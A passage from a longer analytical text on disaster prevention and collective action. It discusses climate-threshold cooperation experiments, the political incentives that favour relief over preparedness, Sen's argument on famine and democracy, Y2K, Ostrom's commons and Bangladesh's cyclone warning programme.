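Many dangerous thresholds, such as the point at which an overfished stock collapses, are known only roughly. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied how this uncertainty affects cooperation, using a game played by 40 groups of ten students at the University of Magdeburg. They did not tell the students that the game had anything to do with the climate. After five practice rounds, each group played once for money. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

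When players know the threshold, keeping their promises is in their interest. A fair share is 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, which cost €6 in total. If the other nine players have bought theirs, a player who buys none saves €6 but loses €15 because the group falls short, and she also loses the €0.75 her chips would have earned her.

If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 1 percent of €15, or €0.15, to the buyer. With the usual €0.05, the chip brings her €0.20, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the game back into an ordinary collective-action problem, in which the group would do best to reach 200 but no player gains by buying the expensive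 chips needed to get there.

The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. The figures in the table are averages per group.

| What players did not know | Target proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
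| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold hurt the groups, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not. Players who did not know the threshold promised more than the others and delivered about half of what they promised. Only four of those 20 groups bought enough chips to have any chance of escaping the disaster, and all four lost the draw. Each of the two failures in the top row happened because one player bought far fewer chips than he or she had pledged. When the threshold is known exactly, every player's contribution is decisive, so one player can make the whole group fail.

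Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the success of the other 18 groups partly to communication, which Milinski's players did not have. The two games also had different payoffs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of communication, but other experiments have found that it helps. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, for example, found that messages between players improved results, although committed free riders ignored them.

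Scientists may have to narrow the range of possible thresholds considerably before cooperation recovers. By the arithmetic above, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer once the range is narrower than about 16 chips, because each chip then removes more than a sixteenth of the risk. Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range step by step in a second experiment with the same payoffs, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided the loss when the threshold was known only to lie between 135 and 165, or between 140 and 160. Four in ten did when it lay between 145 and 155. This is close to what the theory predicts, and it suggests that somewhat better climate science will not be enough to produce agreement.

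Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a more realistic case, in which a warning arrives halfway through. They had 240 people at an Australian university play a ten-round game like Milinski's, with $40 each and with pledges. When everyone knew the threshold was $120, 90 percent of groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30 percent of groups gave as much as $120. Other groups started with that same range and got a warning in round six that narrowed it. A rough warning ($84 to $156) made little difference, but after a precise one ($108 to $132), contributions rose sharply and 70 percent of groups reached $120. With only ten groups in each version, the rise from 30 to 70 percent could be chance.

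The 30 percent figure also overstates the harm from uncertainty. When the threshold could be anywhere between $0 and $240, a group earns the most on average by contributing about $107, and the average group gave $101. These players gave roughly what was best for them as a group, unlike in the Magdeburg collapse. An uncertain threshold therefore reduces contributions in both designs, but how much harm it does depends heavily on the payoffs the experimenter picks.

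### From students to states

Hurlstone and colleagues call the resemblance to climate negotiations "striking and sobering", because governments have also announced a goal and pledged too little to reach it, and may deliver less than they pledged. The resemblance is weak support for the threshold theory, because any theory of free riding predicts the same shortfall. So does the theory that governments make promises abroad that their voters or industries will not accept at home.

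Governments differ from students in ways that make cooperation easier in some respects and harder in others. The players in Magdeburg had identical resources, whereas countries are very unequal. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave players between €20 and €60 instead of €40 each, and reports that they shared the effort unfairly. In another experiment, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made three poor players pay the maximum in the first three rounds and three rich ones pay nothing. The rich players still gave much less once they could choose, unless the group could exchange pledges. Students also lose their own money within the hour, while a minister may be spending other people's money to prevent a loss that falls on her successors. In the laboratory, the experimenter guarantees the threshold, so no player can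 profit by denying that it exists.

However, governments deal with one another for decades and can punish a partner that cheats. They can also write treaties that change countries' incentives without relying on fear of a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining the better choice once others had joined. The treaty on oil pollution from ships used technical standards. Tanker owners want to trade in as many ports as possible, so each country that adopts a standard gives the next one more reason to follow.

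The direction of the laboratory results probably carries over to countries, since the incentive that produces them does not depend on the size of the stakes, but the success rates do not carry over. Barrett and Dannenberg write that countries that knew the exact threshold of a climate disaster would be "virtually assured" of avoiding it, provided that avoiding it costs little relative to the benefit and that negotiators can communicate. Eight groups of students are not enough evidence for that conclusion, and a success rate of eight in ten would still leave an alarming risk of catastrophe.

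### The moon and the ghetto

Some problems are hard even for a single government that faces no free riders. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put men on the moon could not fix its poor city neighborhoods. The United States had money and talented people for both. But the moon program could go ahead without most Americans' cooperation. Teachers, landlords and police did not have to change how they worked, and everyone could see whether the astronauts had landed.

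Nelson later turned this into a question about knowledge. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), he observes that medicine has learned to prevent or cure many once deadly or crippling diseases, while methods of educating children have hardly improved. *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, a set of lecture slides, lists similar gaps between infectious diseases and many cancers, between managing inventories and managing mergers, and between running a computer system and running an economy. The slides attribute these gaps both to differences in resources and to weaker underlying science, which makes progress harder in some fields. Few fields have had more research money than cancer, so a lack of resources is unlikely to explain the slower progress there.

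In 2008, Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, proposed three rules in *Nature* for telling when a technical fix will work. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes them. First, the technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect, so that using it solves the problem. Second, people must be able to judge its effects by criteria that few dispute. Third, research helps most when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

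Vaccines pass all three tests. The injection contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, anyone can count the cases that follow, and researchers have been refining the basic method for more than two centuries. Sarewitz and Nelson say that teaching children to read does badly on all three, and that no method has won out even over a century. The example is less clear than they suggest, because the National Reading Panel in the United States concluded in 2000 that systematic phonics instruction helps. But a teacher still has to apply phonics well to each child every day, so a good teaching method achieves less by itself than a vaccine does.

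The first rule implies that a weak state can achieve with a good vaccine what would otherwise take a strong one, because a technology that contains most of the solution requires less of the officials who deliver it. Sarewitz and Nelson remark that vaccination succeeds in the United States despite a "notoriously dysfunctional health care system". Someone still has to deliver the vaccine, and people still have to accept it. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, suggests that persuading hesitant people may now depend more on trust in public health than on the vaccine's visible effects. *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns against generalizing from vaccines even within one epidemic, because advice about masks and distancing involved uncertain evidence and conflicts of values that no experiment could settle.

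The rules are more useful for identifying where quick progress is likely than for showing where it is impossible. In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue that the rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a body of theory to guide him or a standard device to improve. Almudi and colleagues recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising options, and they offer a way to combine experts' scores from 0 to 1 on each rule. But under one of their axioms, a technology that scores 0 on any rule gets 0 overall, so a committee using their method in the 1790s might well have turned Volta down.

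### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, were more pessimistic. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) they called most problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to "tame" ones such as a chess puzzle. One of the ten properties they listed is that people cannot state a wicked problem without already favoring a solution. Street crime might come from too few police, too many guns or too few jobs, and each diagnosis implies its own remedy. Another is that planners never finish the work and stop only when they run out of time or money. Solutions are also better or worse rather than right or wrong, and each attempt changes the situation permanently. Planners cannot build a highway through a city to see how it works and then undo its effects.

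One objection is that these properties fit almost everything a government does, including what it does well. Drought relief in Zhili in the 1740s succeeded even though it had many of these properties. Officials could always have given more, for example, and they could not rerun the drought. Because the label "wicked" fits successes as well as failures, it cannot predict which will happen. People tend to apply it after a policy has failed, which repeats the mistake of inferring from a flood that the state is weak. In *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe (2019) argue for rejecting the distinction between wicked and tame problems altogether.

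Rittel and Webber were attacking the belief, common among planners at the time, that enough analysis could settle disputes between people who want different things. They were not trying to forecast anything, and their paper is still useful as a warning against that belief. Others have tried to rescue the concept by making it a matter of degree. John Alford and Brian Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, classify problems by how clear the problem and its solution are, and by how far the people involved differ in knowledge and interests. This is an improvement because someone could classify a problem before the outcome is known, and a prediction based on that classification could turn out to be wrong.

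A testable version of the structural view would combine four factors, recorded before a campaign starts: how many parties have to succeed, how precisely they know any threshold, how soon they would find out that a measure is failing, and how many of the people affected want a different result. These scores might explain why reading has improved more slowly than vaccination. They would not explain the contrast between Zhili in 1743 and the Great Leap famine, because neither government depended on other countries to feed its people, but the people in charge had different incentives.

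## The view that political incentives decide

The Qing magistrate who reported a failed harvest and the commune leader who concealed one both did what their superiors rewarded. People who explain crises by political incentives think rulers respond to rewards too, so a government will neglect a problem it could solve when solving it would win no support and ignoring it would bring no penalty. If they are right, this should happen even in rich countries with competent officials.

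The theory applies most directly to prevention. Suppose a mayor can build a flood bank against a flood that has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. Residents notice the higher tax and the construction noise at once, but nobody can see the benefit, which is a flood that doesn't happen. The chance of such a flood during the mayor's four-year term is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent, so any gratitude will probably go to a successor. A mayor who builds nothing and sends out checks after a flood is better off politically, because the recipients know who helped them.

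### Votes for relief and none for preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra tested this theory on American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal programs into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. For each county outside Alaska, they compared spending in the three years before an election with the damage from natural disasters and the vote for the president's party. They removed national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so a county that always votes Republican or often floods does not distort the result.

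Counties that received more disaster relief swung toward the president's party. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person increased the party's vote share by an estimated 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on preparedness won the party no extra votes. Federal spending followed these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

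This neglect was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimate that increasing preparedness spending by 1 percent over two election cycles, or $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million, which saved $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because flood works last longer than four years, Healy and Malhotra also add later savings, which raises the estimate to about $15. They assume that the works deteriorate by 6 percent a year and that money earns 4 percent interest. The $15 estimate is imprecise, because the standard error on the 0.105 percent figure implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average, so if officials fund the most urgent projects first, the next project will return less.

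It is harder to establish why voters ignore preparedness. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than others, although the president who funded them was still in office to claim credit. Who received the money mattered more. The table shows what Healy and Malhotra's estimates imply if spending rises from $1 to $10 a person, with 95 percent margins of error.

| Type of spending | Change in the vote for the president's party (percentage points) |
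|---|---|
| Relief paid directly to individuals | +0.9 (± 0.4) |
| Relief through public bodies, such as clearing debris | −0.1 (± 0.5) |
| Preparedness through public works and services | −0.2 (± 0.3) |
| Preparedness paid directly to individuals | −0.2 (± 1.7) |

Relief work such as clearing debris after a hurricane also earned no votes, even though anyone can see it. Voters may therefore reward personal payments rather than relief itself. If so, they undervalue public goods in general, and the invisibility of prevention explains less than the theory claims. The data are not enough to settle this, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals.

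Later surveys found that people in fire-prone parts of northern California and on hurricane coasts were no more willing to support preparedness spending than people who face little danger, so the remoteness of the threat is unlikely to be the main reason for voters' indifference. Election results also don't prove that voters are foolish. Someone who sees a new flood bank can't easily tell whether the town needed it or the mayor built it as a favor to a contractor, while someone who receives a relief check knows exactly what it is worth.

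Governments may be able to make prevention more popular by publicizing it. In the late 1990s a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in the participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The program was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

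### Famine, elections and newspapers

If voters reward relief, democracies should be good at stopping disasters that develop slowly enough for relief to work, such as famine. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He argues that famines mostly kill the poor, and that a government can prevent these deaths by giving poor people an income, for example through public works, so that they can buy food. But rulers do not starve in a famine, so they need another reason to act. Elections and opposition parties provide one by making famine politically dangerous for the government. A free press tells the public what is happening and makes it hard for ministers to claim ignorance.

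This argument seems to have a gap, because a famine usually threatens less than 10 percent of the population, which is often too few to decide an election. Sen has replied that press coverage turns a much larger part of the public against an "uncaring" government. The argument therefore depends on people reading newspapers and caring about the victims.

Sen's main example is India, which had its last great famine under colonial rule in 1943 and fed its people through a severe drought in 1973. China was doing better economically than India in many ways, yet its government kept the policies of the Great Leap Forward for three years while millions died. But these cases don't isolate the effect of elections, because independence changed much else in India and China differed from India in other ways too.

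Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, avoided some of these difficulties by comparing 16 Indian states with one another between 1958 and 1992. In their model, some politicians always help the needy, others never do, and opportunists help if it improves their chances of reelection. Vulnerable citizens vote for an incumbent if they learn that he has made an effort to help. He wins if

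γσs + (1 − γ)v > ½

where γ is the vulnerable share of the population, σ is their turnout, s is the share of them who have learned of his effort, and v is his support among everyone else. Suppose that γ is 0.4 and σ is 0.6. If better reporting raises s from 0.2 to 0.5, the support he needs from everyone else falls from 75 to 63 percent. An opportunist whose efforts nobody hears about has no reason to make any.

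The states behaved roughly as the model predicts. After a 10 percent fall in food production, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed 1 percent more public food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28 percent more. Disaster relief spending also rose more with flood damage where circulation was higher. Both responses were stronger where turnout was higher and where the parties were more evenly matched. State income had no detectable effect on either kind of help.

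Newspaper circulation might just reflect an educated population that would demand more from its government anyway. Besley and Burgess's best evidence against this is that only newspapers in local languages made a difference, though education should also increase the circulation of English and Hindi papers. The study is good evidence that publicity makes elected governments more responsive. It does not show that they respond enough to prevent a famine, because it measured food and money rather than deaths, and the extra food was small relative to the shortfall.

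Critics point to several famines in democracies. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) describes the 1966–67 drought in the Indian state of Bihar. One survey found that average intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200, and the recorded death rate rose from about 10 per thousand to 13.9. In a state of some 50 million people, that increase implies almost 200,000 extra deaths. However, a normal death rate of 10 per thousand is implausibly low for a poor state in the 1960s, so officials must have missed many deaths, and part of the increase may reflect better counting.

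Malawi is harder for Sen to explain. Floods cut the maize harvest by about 30 percent in 2001, less than two years after an election that international observers had judged substantially free and fair. Estimates of the resulting deaths range from a few hundred to 85,000. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, thinks that thousands died because a weak government depended on foreign donors with whom it had fallen out. On this account, Malawi lacked capacity more than will, whereas Sen assumes that a government that tries to stop a famine can. The press was also weaker than the constitution suggested. In a survey in 2000, 43 percent of Malawians said they never got news from newspapers, and the government controlled the only national radio stations.

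In other cases the victims had little political influence. Southern Sudan suffered a severe famine in the late 1980s, when Sudan had competitive elections and a free press. According to Myhrvold-Hanssen, southerners had too few seats in the National Assembly, and the press largely ignored them. *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) reports similar explanations for Bihar and Niger. These cases contradict Sen's claim about democracies but support the broader theory that a government protects the people whose suffering could threaten its hold on power. To test that theory without circular reasoning, a researcher has to measure a group's influence before the harvest fails, for instance by counting its seats in parliament.

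Broader data support Sen, but less strongly than they appear to. The World Peace Foundation analyzed 22 famines in Africa since independence and found that 13 occurred under closed autocracies, eight under autocracies that held elections, one in an electoral democracy (Nigeria in 2016) and none in liberal democracies. Malawi in 2002 must either be missing from the list or be classed as an autocracy. The list covers about 2,500 country-years, or roughly one famine for every 114. If liberal democracies account for only 100 of those country-years, for example, they could easily have had no famines by chance. Seventeen of the famines also occurred during conflicts, which damage both democracy and harvests.

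Sen concedes that Indian democracy has done much less about chronic undernourishment, poor schools and lack of basic health care than about the threat of famine. The incentive theory would predict this, because newspapers report a sudden famine but not hunger that stays the same from year to year. The same pressures can lead an elected government to send food quickly in a drought and to neglect flood banks.

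### When a disaster opens a window

Disasters make the danger visible, but they only sometimes correct this neglect. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, explains why, drawing on interviews with people in American health and transportation policy. It describes three processes that run largely independently. People come to see some condition as a problem, often after a crisis. Specialists develop and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested. Elections, public opinion and interest groups change what politicians are willing to support. A "policy window" opens when a problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to connect the problem, a proposal and political support, and it usually closes soon afterward.

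California's levees fit this account well. In January 2005, experts called the risk of flooding in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Engineers knew how to strengthen the banks, but the work lacked political support. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and in 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64 percent of the vote. Support reached 67 percent in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would protect other places. Voters who give presidents no credit for preparedness may therefore still support it when asked directly.

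Katrina was unusual. In Healy and Malhotra's data on American counties, disaster damage led to more relief but not to more preparedness. One reason may be the kind of criticism that follows disasters. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) said that critics of its response to the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on poor help for victims, and that this partly explained the agency's growing emphasis on relief. So a disaster can make reform possible, but the proposal that passes may be for faster relief payments rather than stronger buildings.

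Windows also close before the work is done. Kingdon noted that people may feel they have dealt with a problem once they have passed a law, or lose interest when they see the cost. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. Even after Katrina, attention faded. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The change in the question exaggerates the fall. This pattern is a reason to doubt that a warning shot, a harmful event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger is real, will lead to lasting reform.

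Kingdon's account explains past reforms better than it predicts new ones, because people tend to identify a policy window after a reform has passed. But it does suggest checking, before a disaster happens, whether specialists have a workable proposal ready and whether anyone with access to power is prepared to promote it.

### The Year 2000 problem

Governments and companies could see the Year 2000 problem coming, with a fixed deadline at the end of 1999. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s had saved memory by storing years as two digits. Memory cost around $1 per byte in the early 1960s, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, so leaving out the "19" could save about $2 per date. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 and get 34. In 2000, it would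 subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Programmers expected owners to replace these systems long before 2000, but many were still in use.

Repairing a program meant finding every date in it and either adding the missing digits or telling the computer to read low numbers as years after 2000. Some faults were in hardware, which owners had to replace. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* estimates that preparation cost around $300 billion worldwide. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, written soon after the event, gives a range of $200 billion to $500 billion, of which the United States spent $100 billion. Companies repeatedly underestimated the work. AT&T raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million.

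Two features of the problem help to explain why people did so much to prevent a harm that nobody had yet suffered. The first was the fixed date. No executive or minister could assume that the trouble would come in a successor's term, and nobody could argue for another year of delay. Experiments with known and unknown thresholds suggest that such certainty matters. The second was that each program had an owner who stood to suffer if it failed. A bank that left its programs alone risked its own records and customers, so it had a reason to pay for repairs even if nobody else did. Regulators also knew whom to question. Senator Robert Bennett raised the issue in Congress in 1996, and in early 1997 he and a colleague wrote to six financial regulators to ask whether they and the firms they supervised were ready.

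Even so, most of the work came late. While the deadline was still decades away, it prompted no more action than the uncertain risk of a flood. Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, called the repairs a success but also a sign of long-term shortsightedness, and argued that serious disruption could have followed without the media hype of the final six months.

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Bennett's committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted", but the economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), judges most of the spending to have been "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". Skeptics like him point out that Italy, Russia, South Korea and Paraguay seem to have done little to prepare and still had few problems. Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009) adds that many organizations began their 2000 financial year in April or July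 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and had no serious problems. It also complains that governments relied on anecdotes and on consultants who stood to profit, without any serious scientific study of the danger.

Defenders of the repairs have several answers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* argues that Russia and the developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. This is reasonable but does not explain Italy or South Korea. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* reports that many countries did more in the final months than outsiders realized, with help from countries that had started early. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett also claimed that people abroad had kept quiet about failures out of embarrassment.

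The point about early starters matters most, because once a software company has corrected a program, customers everywhere can install the new version. A country that spent little could therefore benefit from repairs that others had paid for, and its good fortune doesn't show what would have happened without any repairs. But it suggests that many organizations could have spent less, for instance by correcting their most important systems and fixing the rest only if they failed. The financial-year evidence also suggests this, but only for accounting and planning software, because machines that use the current date were still running on 1999 dates. Probably some of the repairs were essential and much of the remaining expense was unnecessary, but nobody has good evidence of the proportions.

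### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

A quiet New Year after repairs is weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that it was. If the danger is real, disaster follows 90 percent of the time without repairs and 5 percent of the time with them. If it isn't, nothing happens either way. After a quiet New Year, someone who remembers the repairs should still put the chance that the danger was real at 49 percent (0.475 ÷ 0.975). Someone who forgets them will lower the estimate to 9 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.55) and may well oppose paying for the next repair.

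This is bad for competent officials but convenient for wasteful ones, who can claim credit for averting a disaster that was never going to happen. Voters therefore have some reason to distrust both. They could tell the two apart more easily if officials recorded the faults they found before the deadline and tracked what happened to those who did nothing. In 1999 the Senate committee reported that testers had found faults needing repair in medical devices, water and electricity controls, and runway lighting. These findings show that the problem was real, but not how much damage the faults would have done. To see the effects of doing nothing, a government could have left some unimportant systems unrepaired and published the results, but an official who did that would have taken the blame for every failure and received little thanks for the knowledge.

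## The view that trust and local organisation decide

People whom no government commands or pays do much of the work in a crisis. In the drought of 1920–21 in northern China, villages and charities fed many people whom a divided state could not help. Those who emphasize trust and local organization think this kind of cooperation matters more than the strength of the state. In their view, a strong state will struggle if people ignore its warnings and hide bad news from it, and a poor country can do well if neighbors help one another and believe what officials tell them.

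### How trust changes what people do

Most crisis measures depend on people who could get away with ignoring them. The economists Besley and Dann give the example of a lockdown, in which each person bears the burden of staying at home but everyone shares the benefit. People are more willing to follow the rules if they trust others to do the same, so the government needs less enforcement. Trust also affects what officials know. A farmer may not report a leak in the dike if he expects punishment rather than help, just as commune leaders kept quiet about their harvests in 1959.

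Neighbors can help each other without officials. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich, in *Social Capital in Post Disaster Recovery*, describes this aid as informal insurance. He also argues that social ties affect whether victims move away or stay and demand better treatment.

Trust alone does not solve a collective-action problem. In the earlier example of the flood bank, a selfish Upper Town does better by not paying even if it is certain that Lower Town will pay. This can change if the bank needs rebuilding every year and each district pays only as long as the other always has. Let δ be the probability that there will be another year. Upper Town earns 2 a year by paying, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). If it stops paying, it earns 4 once and nothing afterward. Paying is therefore better if δ is above ½.

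This assumes that Lower Town always notices a missed payment. If it notices only with probability q, paying is better if

δ > 1/(1 + q)

Neighbors who walk along the bank every day notice nearly everything, so δ needs to be only a little above 0.5. If q is 0.1, δ has to be above 0.91. People who expect to meet again and can monitor one another with almost no effort can therefore sustain cooperation that strangers can't.

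### Ostrom's conditions for lasting cooperation

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom mainly studied common-pool resources, such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. As with a public good, it is hard to keep anyone from using them, but whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. Ostrom found many communities that had solved the problem of overuse themselves. Many readers had concluded that this was impossible after the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share an open pasture will ruin it.

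One of the examples in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps whose residents have managed their summer pastures together for about five centuries. Under a rule from 1517, nobody may send more cows up the mountain than he can feed through the winter. Families grow their winter hay on their own land, so this limits the total herd. The rule is easy to enforce because villagers already count the cows at the start of summer to work out each family's share of the cheese, and the official who collects the fines keeps half of them. Outsiders who buy land in the village do not get grazing rights with it.

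Fishers at Bodrum, on the Aegean coast of Turkey, were less successful. In the 1970s, trawlers and boats serving tourists began to compete with the small boats that already worked there. Nobody could limit how many people fished, and the groups had different equipment and conflicting interests. The local cooperative failed to settle their disputes and broke up in the early 1980s.

Ostrom compared many such cases and derived eight conditions that lasting institutions tend to meet. They clearly define who may use the resource and where it ends. Their rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more. Most users can take part in changing the rules. The monitors are users themselves or answer to them. Penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders, and there is a quick, cheap way to settle disputes. The government accepts the users' right to make rules. Institutions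 for large resources have several layers of organization, one inside another. Ostrom and her colleagues found no group that ended cooperation for good after one offense, which is what the districts do in the calculation above.

A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported these conditions. Ostrom's colleagues also eventually compared 229 irrigation systems in Nepal. Those run by farmers tended to grow more rice, share water more fairly and stay in better repair than those run by the government. This may be partly because farmers are more likely to organize where irrigation is easy, although the researchers tried to adjust for differences in the environment.

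Experiments avoid this problem. In one, people from ten Colombian villages decided how much to harvest from an imaginary shared forest. In five villages, the players could talk between rounds. In the other five, the researchers imposed the ideal limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection and a penalty for exceeding it. Players under this weakly enforced limit took more than those who could talk and had no rule, though more frequent inspections might have changed the result.

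### Panic and spontaneous help

People often organise themselves in sudden disasters, even without the decades that villagers can spend improving their grazing rules. The sociologists Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, who helped to found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, seldom found panic or looting. In most of the earthquakes, fires and floods that they and others studied, people stayed with their families, helped strangers and formed new groups to search for victims. People fled in panic mostly when they believed that their only way out was about to close. Emergency planners have often expected panic and looting, and officials who expect disorder can do harm, for instance by delaying a warning or by assigning soldiers to guard shops when they could be digging for survivors.

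After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, neighbors and relatives freed about three-quarters of the people rescued from collapsed buildings, according to a widely cited estimate. The figure may exaggerate their advantage over professional rescuers, who arrived later and were left with the harder cases.

There are exceptions, such as the widespread looting that Quarantelli himself documented on the Caribbean island of St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Most of this research also concerns sudden disasters in which helping others is fairly safe once the worst has passed. In an epidemic, someone who visits a sick neighbor may spread the disease.

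### Social ties and recovery

Aldrich asks why some neighborhoods recover from disasters faster than others. In *Social, not physical, infrastructure*, he compared 39 Tokyo neighborhoods after the 1923 earthquake. He measured social ties by turnout in local elections and the number of political demonstrations, and recovery by population growth. In one analysis, he matched neighborhoods with strong ties to otherwise similar neighborhoods with weaker ones. Social ties predicted population recovery better than earthquake damage, population density, education or wealth did.

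Aldrich's book *Building Resilience* (2012) opens with the New Orleans neighborhood around Mary Queen of Vietnam, a Vietnamese Catholic church. Incomes there were below average, and he found no evidence that the government gave residents special help after Hurricane Katrina. Yet within two years about 90 percent of residents and businesses had returned, while much of the city was still empty.

These results are suggestive, but voting and demonstrating are indirect measures of whether neighbors help one another. People who are fond of their neighborhood may be more likely both to vote and to return, whether or not neighbors help one another. Matching cannot remove a difference that nobody measured. The sample is also small, at 39 neighborhoods.

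Close ties can also harm people who lack them. LSE's *Book review* (2013) quotes Aldrich's remark that tight local networks have a "double-edged quality" after a disaster, because they help those nearby but not necessarily those farther away. After the 2004 tsunami, village councils in Tamil Nadu, India, obtained aid for their members but often left out Dalits (members of the lowest castes) and widows. In New Orleans, neighborhoods with high turnout were better at keeping out trailers for people who had lost their homes. Comparing neighborhoods can therefore overstate what social ties do for a whole city, since one neighborhood may gain at the expense of another.

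Aldrich (2018) distinguishes three kinds of ties. Bonding ties connect similar people, such as relatives. Bridging ties connect different groups, and linking ties connect residents to people in authority. A neighborhood with only bonding ties may look after its own members well but have nobody who can get a ministry to repair the water main.

### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh has had more success against cyclones than its income would suggest, and its warning system relies mostly on volunteers. On November 12, 1970, when the country was still East Pakistan, a cyclone drove the sea over the low islands of the Ganges Delta. Many estimates put the deaths at about 300,000, but *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque, Hashizume and colleagues) gives a figure of 500,000. Fewer than 1 percent of residents evacuated, according to figures collected in *Non-evacuation to cyclone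 shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* (Alam, 2026).

After independence, the government and the Red Crescent Society set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme. *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders* (Paul 2008) describes how it works. The weather service in Dhaka forecasts the storm and alerts the program, whose local offices have radios. Village teams then warn people with megaphones and hand sirens, help them reach shelter and give first aid afterward. At the time of the study, the program had 159 full-time employees and 42,675 volunteers. Villagers choose the volunteers, who are often teachers or community leaders.

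*Building Resilience from the Grassroots* (Haque, Haider and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program had 76,000 volunteers by 2022, about half of them women. It argues that female volunteers reach women whom the program might otherwise miss. Some women avoid shelters because they fear harassment there.

The government also built embankments and, with foreign donors, built concrete shelters that hold 500 to 2,500 people each. Maintenance was poor, and by the time of Paul's study, erosion or neglect had damaged or emptied 1,576 of the 3,976 shelters built by the mid-1990s.

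The table compares the 1970 storm with two later severe cyclones.

| Cyclone | Deaths | Residents who evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 to 500,000 | under 1% |
| Gorky, 1991 | about 140,000 | 31% |
| Sidr, 2007 | 3,400 to 4,200 | 41% |

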